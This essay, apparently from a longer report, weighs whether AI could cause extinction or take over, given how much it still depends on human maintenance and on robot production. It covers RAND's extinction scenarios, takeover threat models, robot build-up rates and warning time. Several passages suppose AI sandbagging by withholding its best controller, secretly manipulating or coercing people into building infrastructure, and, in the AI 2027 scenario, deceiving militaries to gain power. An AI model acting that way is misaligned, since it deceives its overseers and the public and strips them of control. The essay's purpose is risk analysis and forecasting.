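Vermeer's team at RAND asked what an AI would need to kill everyone. Their hypothesis was that AI poses no definite extinction threat because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out for an AI to kill them all. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The team could not rule out extinction by disease, though a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. The heating scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out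 humanity* (2025) reports that the team accepted that industrial gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

The team concluded from these scenarios that an AI would need all four capabilities set out earlier. The fourth, operating without human maintainers, is similar to Cotra's idea of self-sufficiency but less demanding, because the AI would have to last only until no people were left. After most people had died, it would still have to find the remaining isolated groups. RAND expects that by then the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

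An AI's need for human maintenance protects people in two ways. An AI that wants to survive has a reason not to kill the people who maintain it. And if an AI attacks people anyway, because it doesn't care about surviving or fails to think ahead, it will probably stop working before it can reach the last survivors. The second protection is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what the AI wants.

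It works less well for the heating scenario. Some of the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep warming the planet after the AI had stopped. The Sociable lists the three capabilities that RAND considered the minimum for this scenario, and running without people is not among them. This seems to conflict with the claim that an AI would always need all four capabilities. RAND also warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the survivors might die out even if the AI never reached them.

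Forecasts of human extinction don't always make clear whether the AI survives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. If he means extinction caused by an AI that outlives people, his estimate is compatible with Cotra's forecast but not with Lee's, since Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI below 10% even in 20 years. Someone who accepted both Lee's and Hubinger's estimates would have to expect mostly disasters in which the AI also destroyed itself.

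### An AI that can wait

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that an AI already in control would be in no hurry. It also argues that an AI could gain control without killing many people. It cites the Netherlands, which had about nine million people and surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, or roughly 0.01%. A conqueror needs to convince people that resistance is hopeless, which takes far fewer deaths than extinction.

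The example supports the claim about numbers, but Germany had already invaded with an army and could have bombed more cities. The example therefore gives no reason to think that an AI could force a surrender without soldiers, drones or some other credible threat.

The need for RAND's fourth capability, operating without human maintainers, would be a serious obstacle from the start if an AI had to kill everyone in a single campaign. But if the AI already ruled, it could have people build and test the machines that would replace them, and become self-sufficient while they were still alive. Cotra expects that an AI might get there partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. Lee's obstacles would still apply, and would determine how long the AI had to wait before it could do without people.

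Like RAND's study, the figures on chip factories are therefore evidence about extinction and provide little evidence about takeover. A chip factory that cannot run without technicians needs them whether they work for people or for an AI. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because she is interested in takeover, but she thinks takeover could come first, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

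She does think the milestone helps people look for early signs of a takeover. An AI that tried to seize power now would have to make itself less dependent on people, so it might acquire robots, hoard spare parts or automate a power station. But AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do all of these things.

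## How fast could the physical gap close?

AI's weakness at physical work can protect people only while it lasts. It could end if AI learned to control existing robots much better, if factories produced far more robots, or if an AI invented a technology that made robots unnecessary.

### Better control of existing robots

Better robot control could arrive fastest, since it would spread as software. AI could help develop it by writing control software, building simulations for robots to practise in, and choosing which experiments to run. AI is already good at some of this work. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, took minutes to program a robot dog, a task that had taken people hours.

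How much this speeds up research as a whole depends on the work that AI can't speed up. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the problem with a shopping trip in If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the journey to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

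1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

If half the time in a robotics project goes to trials with real robots, even instant coding and analysis would only double the project's speed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a more intelligent AI would learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once. That would help, but running 1,000 trials at once takes 1,000 robots. Better simulations could replace some trials, though simulations still work less well for handling objects than for walking.

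So far, there is little sign that AI has made research dramatically faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Cotra describes a METR trial in which using AI slowed software developers down. Cotra didn't expect that to remain true, and coding tools have improved a great deal since. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Yet in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its own pace of development. Most AI research needs no physical trials, so if AI has not doubled the pace there, it has probably not done so in robotics either. A smaller gain could still add up over several years.

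Progress could speed up suddenly if AI research started to feed on itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this depends on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each improvement lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they can then make the next improvement. If each doubling of effort brings only 0.7 of a doubling in quality, the gains shrink every time. The total number of doublings in effort would be:

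1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3

The AI research workforce would then level off at about ten times its original size. Estimates from past research suggest that the true figure could be below one but has a good chance of being higher. Even a fast loop would improve only the AI researchers, who would still have to test their robot controllers on robots.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and that robot bodies would not limit it. He points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Amputees have also farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. The hooks are good evidence that crude hands can do a lot under skilled control, although the wearer feels some of the force through the arm.

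Even with perfect control, an AI could use only the robots that already exist, and only about 50,000 of those are humanoids. A breakthrough in control would therefore matter mainly because it would give companies a reason to build many more.

### Building more robots

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how fast production could grow with people running the factories and no robots helping to build robots. They suppose that demand soars at the end of 2027 because robots have become very useful. They think the world could clearly be making humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

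These estimates draw partly on wartime production. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War's sudden demand for aircraft, and 2.8-fold a year once that demand began. In the most comparable cases, such a shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. But building an American synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with massive government funding.

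The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six reducers of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. The most humanoids that manufacturers could build, if nobody else used any, would be:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 a year

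Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand were high enough. Dexterous robot hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

Growth could be much faster if robots built robots. Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, calls this an industrial explosion and sets out the case for it in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They also discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week.

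Binder calculates how fast an economy of self-copying machines could grow, using US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. As a toy example, suppose an economy makes only one product, a general-purpose machine, and that making 100 of them takes a year and uses up 50 old ones. The economy could then grow from 100 machines to 200 after one year and 400 after two. With 402 industries, he looks for the mix of products that grows fastest without any input running short.

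Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If people consumed half of that output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy can't grow like this because there aren't enough workers to staff the new factories. He expects a slower start, since the machine tools needed to build robots are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time, and another two to double again.

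Binder considers his estimate conservative because it assumes no new technology. But it also assumes that AI can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. The tables can show how fast an economy would grow once automated, but not how hard it would be to automate, because they record what a chip factory buys and omit the tacit knowledge of the technicians who keep it running.

### The build-up in AI 2027

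*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, describes such a build-up. In the version that ends badly, a superintelligent AI convinces the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual regulations do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come to build the factories, and the AI gives them detailed instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

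That is 12 million robots a year, two years before Denain and Rivière think making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible. However, the scenario includes many kinds of robot, and some are much easier to make than humanoids. Each year, the world already produces about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners).

In the scenario, the robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it could trade with people. One of the authors' reasons is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory produces about 750,000 cars a year, each weighing about two tons:

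750,000 × 2 = 1.5 million tons

The authors estimate that the factory weighs well under a million tons. But a car factory cannot make another car factory, and this comparison leaves out the steelworks, chip plants and other suppliers the factory depends on. Binder's tables include those suppliers, so his calculation is better evidence for yearly doubling.

*AI 2027* also compares the build-up to the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Its authors guess that a million superintelligent AI systems could convert factories about five times faster. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, describes the most famous wartime example, the bomber factory that the government asked Ford to build at Willow Run. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Alexander says the scenario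 has AI do in one year what took people three. He is sceptical, but says he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

Willow Run already had talented managers, nearly unlimited money and government support. An AI could therefore beat its record only by saving time on construction, machinery and training. That might be possible for a single plant, since Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months under human managers. It would be harder for a whole supply chain, where one late part can delay everything else.

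### When would 100 million robots be working?

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra asked him whether people should simply extrapolate the trend once robots have good enough bodies and production is doubling every year. The two disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of such a trend.

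Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 robots in the first year and output doubles every year. If the robots never wear out, the number working at the end of year *n* is:

10,000 × (2^*n* − 1)

This comes to a total of about 82 million robots by the end of year 13 and 164 million by the end of year 14, so the total passes 100 million during year 14. If each robot lasts two years, only those built in the latest two years still work. In year 14 that is 41 million plus 82 million, or 123 million, so the number of working robots also passes 100 million that year.

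If each robot lasts only a week, as in Lee's example, and nobody can repair it, one fifty-second of a year's output is working at any time, and the number of working robots reaches 100 million in year 20. Cutting the robots' lifespan to about a hundredth therefore delays the target by only six years, provided output keeps doubling. But by then factories would be making 5.2 billion robots a year, more than one for every two people on Earth. Shortages would probably have slowed production long before that.

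Slower growth makes a much bigger difference:

| Growth in yearly output | Robots never wear out | Each lasts two years | Each lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | Year 8 | Year 8 | Year 11 |
| Doubles every year | Year 14 | Year 14 | Year 20 |
| Doubles every two years | Year 25 | Year 27 | Year 39 |
| Grows by 20% a year | Year 42 | Year 49 | Year 74 |

Humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months, but Denain and Rivière think this rate is probably anomalous because so few are made. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, takes about eight years to double. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast of 3 billion humanoids by 2060. To reach that from about 50,000 in 2026, the number of humanoids would have to double roughly every two years.

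If 2025 counts as year one, yearly doubling would bring the total to 100 million in about 2038. But year one may have to be the year a robot can first do most human jobs, and nobody knows when that will be.

An AI might need far fewer than 100 million robots, especially if people were still doing most of the work. Lee accepts that an AI needing only 1,000 humanoid bodies could manage even if they broke down every week. Replacing them all weekly would take 52,000 robots a year, about as many humanoids as manufacturers were on course to ship in 2026.

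### What could slow a build-up

Money would probably not be the main obstacle once robots worked well. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor paid at $30 an hour. Over the 168 hours in a week it would save $5,040, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Investors have also been willing to fund robots long before they work that well. In *Rethinking AI*, the writer Sarah Constantin says she used to think nobody would put serious money into robots trained with AI, because simulations worked badly and training in the real world was expensive. She feels "a little silly" about this now that the humanoid maker Figure has raised $675 million.

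A robot that lasted only a week would never earn back its price. Binder found that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow an automated economy. Replacing robots ten times as often would raise costs by about as much, so such an economy could run on fairly fragile ones. But a robot that lasts a week needs replacing about 100 times as often as one that lasts two years, far more than the tenfold increase Binder considered.

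Building the factories would take time, but the workforce needed would not be impossibly large. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited money, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. They calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These figures exclude parts suppliers.

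Raw materials seem to be a weaker constraint on growth. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little. Oil would run short, and an economy that also stopped using coal and gas would double closer to every two years than every year.

Some jobs might resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold without more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could help with the last one. Moving workers this way works less well for scattered jobs, like those in Lee's examples, or for work that depends on tacit knowledge.

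Governments could slow a build-up by refusing permits. Binder doubts they could stop it for good, because the factories could move to another country, which would grow rich and powerful. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he similarly argues that competition would make restraint unstable. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in this competition. But a country that welcomed robot factories would still need parts and chips from elsewhere. As long as a few companies make most of the advanced chips, the governments that regulate them could hold back a build-up in other countries too.

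Mainstream forecasts for factory automation are much lower. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports that the consulting firm Roland Berger expects sales of automation equipment to grow by 6–7% a year in the late 2020s. At that rate, sales would take at least ten years to double. Forecasters presumably don't assume that AI will soon be able to do most human work, so their forecasts are weak evidence about what would happen if it could.

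### Machines too small to see

An AI might not need robot factories if it could invent microscopic machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that living cells prove such machines are possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from their *If Anyone Builds It*, describes algae as tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. The algae's ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions and so can make a vast range of structures.

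Daily doubling is extraordinarily fast. One gram of material that doubled every day would become about 140 million tonnes in 47 days:

2^47 grams ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 grams

Real algae run out of light and nutrients long before that. Artificial machines would also need energy and materials, so how fast they can copy themselves doesn't show how far they could spread.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an intelligent designer to improve on biology, because evolution has to work through small changes that are each useful. The nerve to a giraffe's larynx, for example, runs down its neck and back up because the animal inherited the layout from fish. Proteins are also weak materials, held in shape by forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. An engineer could plan several changes at once and choose stronger materials. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers may be unable to build something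 that is physically possible.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical review of research in this area, quotes an earlier scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a superintelligent AI designs proteins, gets outside laboratories to make the components, and uses them to build several generations of increasingly capable machines. Nearly every stage would have to work with little trial and error for this to happen quickly.

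Constantin now expects the industry to build AI as intelligent as people, but she still thinks an AI can master the physical world only by interacting with it. In her view, papers and manuals leave out too much for an AI to invent devices that work on the first try. She is willing to bet that no drug will enter clinical trials without laboratory experiments before the animal tests, however good AI becomes at predicting how proteins fold.

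*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* points out that scientists can't simulate many complex systems from basic laws, so they rely on approximate models and check them by experiment. An AI might improve these simulations, but the essay argues that it is extremely unlikely to be able to simulate a complex nanomachine outright. The essay describes existing biology as a good starting point for machines that copy themselves, but argues that getting a network of them to do something useful would still be difficult.

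These objections concern speed more than possibility. A project that needs 50 rounds of week-long experiments, one after another, will take almost a year even if the AI needs no time to think between rounds. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that superintelligent AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, but that would not shorten an experiment that depends on how fast cells grow. The AI could, however, need fewer rounds if it tested thousands of designs in each one. Nobody knows whether it would need five rounds or 5,000, and the answer could change the forecast from weeks to decades.

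Cotra is more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares. Her scenario relies on laboratory work by people and robots, so it includes the experiments Constantin considers essential. She does not predict that it will happen, but finds it hard to argue that the chance is very low.

GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found no expert consensus on whether the most ambitious version, building objects atom by atom, is feasible. It reported that academics paid the idea little explicit attention, although related fields were active. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests making arguments about the pace of development more precise by choosing a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they have, and then estimating how long the work would take. For microscopic machines, the estimate should also include how many experiments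 are needed and how long each would take.

### How much warning would people get?

People outside the company might get almost no warning that control of existing robots had improved, because the improvement could arrive in an ordinary software update. Developers would probably notice earlier, when their robots began to succeed at tasks they had not been trained for. But if an AI wrote the new controller and was hiding its abilities, it might withhold the best version. The number of suitable robots would still limit the damage.

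A large build-up of robots would be much easier to notice, because someone has to construct factories, connect them to electricity and order millions of reducers. But most of the growth comes at the end. If the number of robots doubled every year from 10,000, there would be only about 1.3 million after seven of the 14 years, just over 1% of the final target. Going from 10 million to 100 million would take a little over three years. If people waited until robots were common before making rules, most of the warning time would have passed.

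Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI will probably be better than any human expert at every kind of remote work. She thinks that, with the help of human labour, it might then take AI only a year or two to get enough robots to run the mines and factories that produce more AI. People would have more time to prepare if they started when AI became that capable at remote work, instead of waiting for the robots.

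Self-copying microscopic machines could give the least warning, because the work might take place in an ordinary-looking laboratory. But if the critics are right about experiments, the AI would need staff, equipment and deliveries for months or years, and any of these could expose the work.

### Would people see a threat?

People could watch a robot build-up for years and still not want to stop it. The Economist reports that many manufacturers can't find enough skilled workers as populations age, and that Western governments are subsidising new factories. Both would welcome more robots. Humanoids performed kung fu at China's televised Spring Festival Gala in 2026, and China-US Focus' *The Robot Revolution is Upon Us* (2026) presents leadership in humanoids as a major economic and strategic advantage.

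Others see the same machines as a danger. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* argues that tens of millions of mobile, networked robots would be a larger force than any human army in history. This applies only to robots that could fight. Ten million warehouse arms would be useless as soldiers, although the factories that made them might be able to switch to making weapons.

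In *AI 2027*, most people welcome the new economy. The AI helps workers who lose their jobs, medicine improves, and the public ignores the few people who warn that the AI is gathering power. Earlier predictions of disaster have not come true, so people trust the AI more with each week that passes without one. The scenario is fiction, and real voters might object to pollution, unemployment or the loss of farmland.

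People's attitudes may also depend on how fast they expect change. Cotra notes that many people who want faster AI development expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and hope to cut that to 35. People who fear a catastrophe often expect an upheaval within a few years or less, and want to slow it to ten years. Someone who expected robots to spread slowly would have little reason to worry about the first million of them.

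Governments are more likely to worry about robots in another country than at home. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead makes four times as much as its rival. A government that expected this might try to negotiate limits, but it might also waive its own rules to catch up, as the US and Chinese governments both do in *AI 2027*. Fear of a rival's robots could therefore make the build-up faster.
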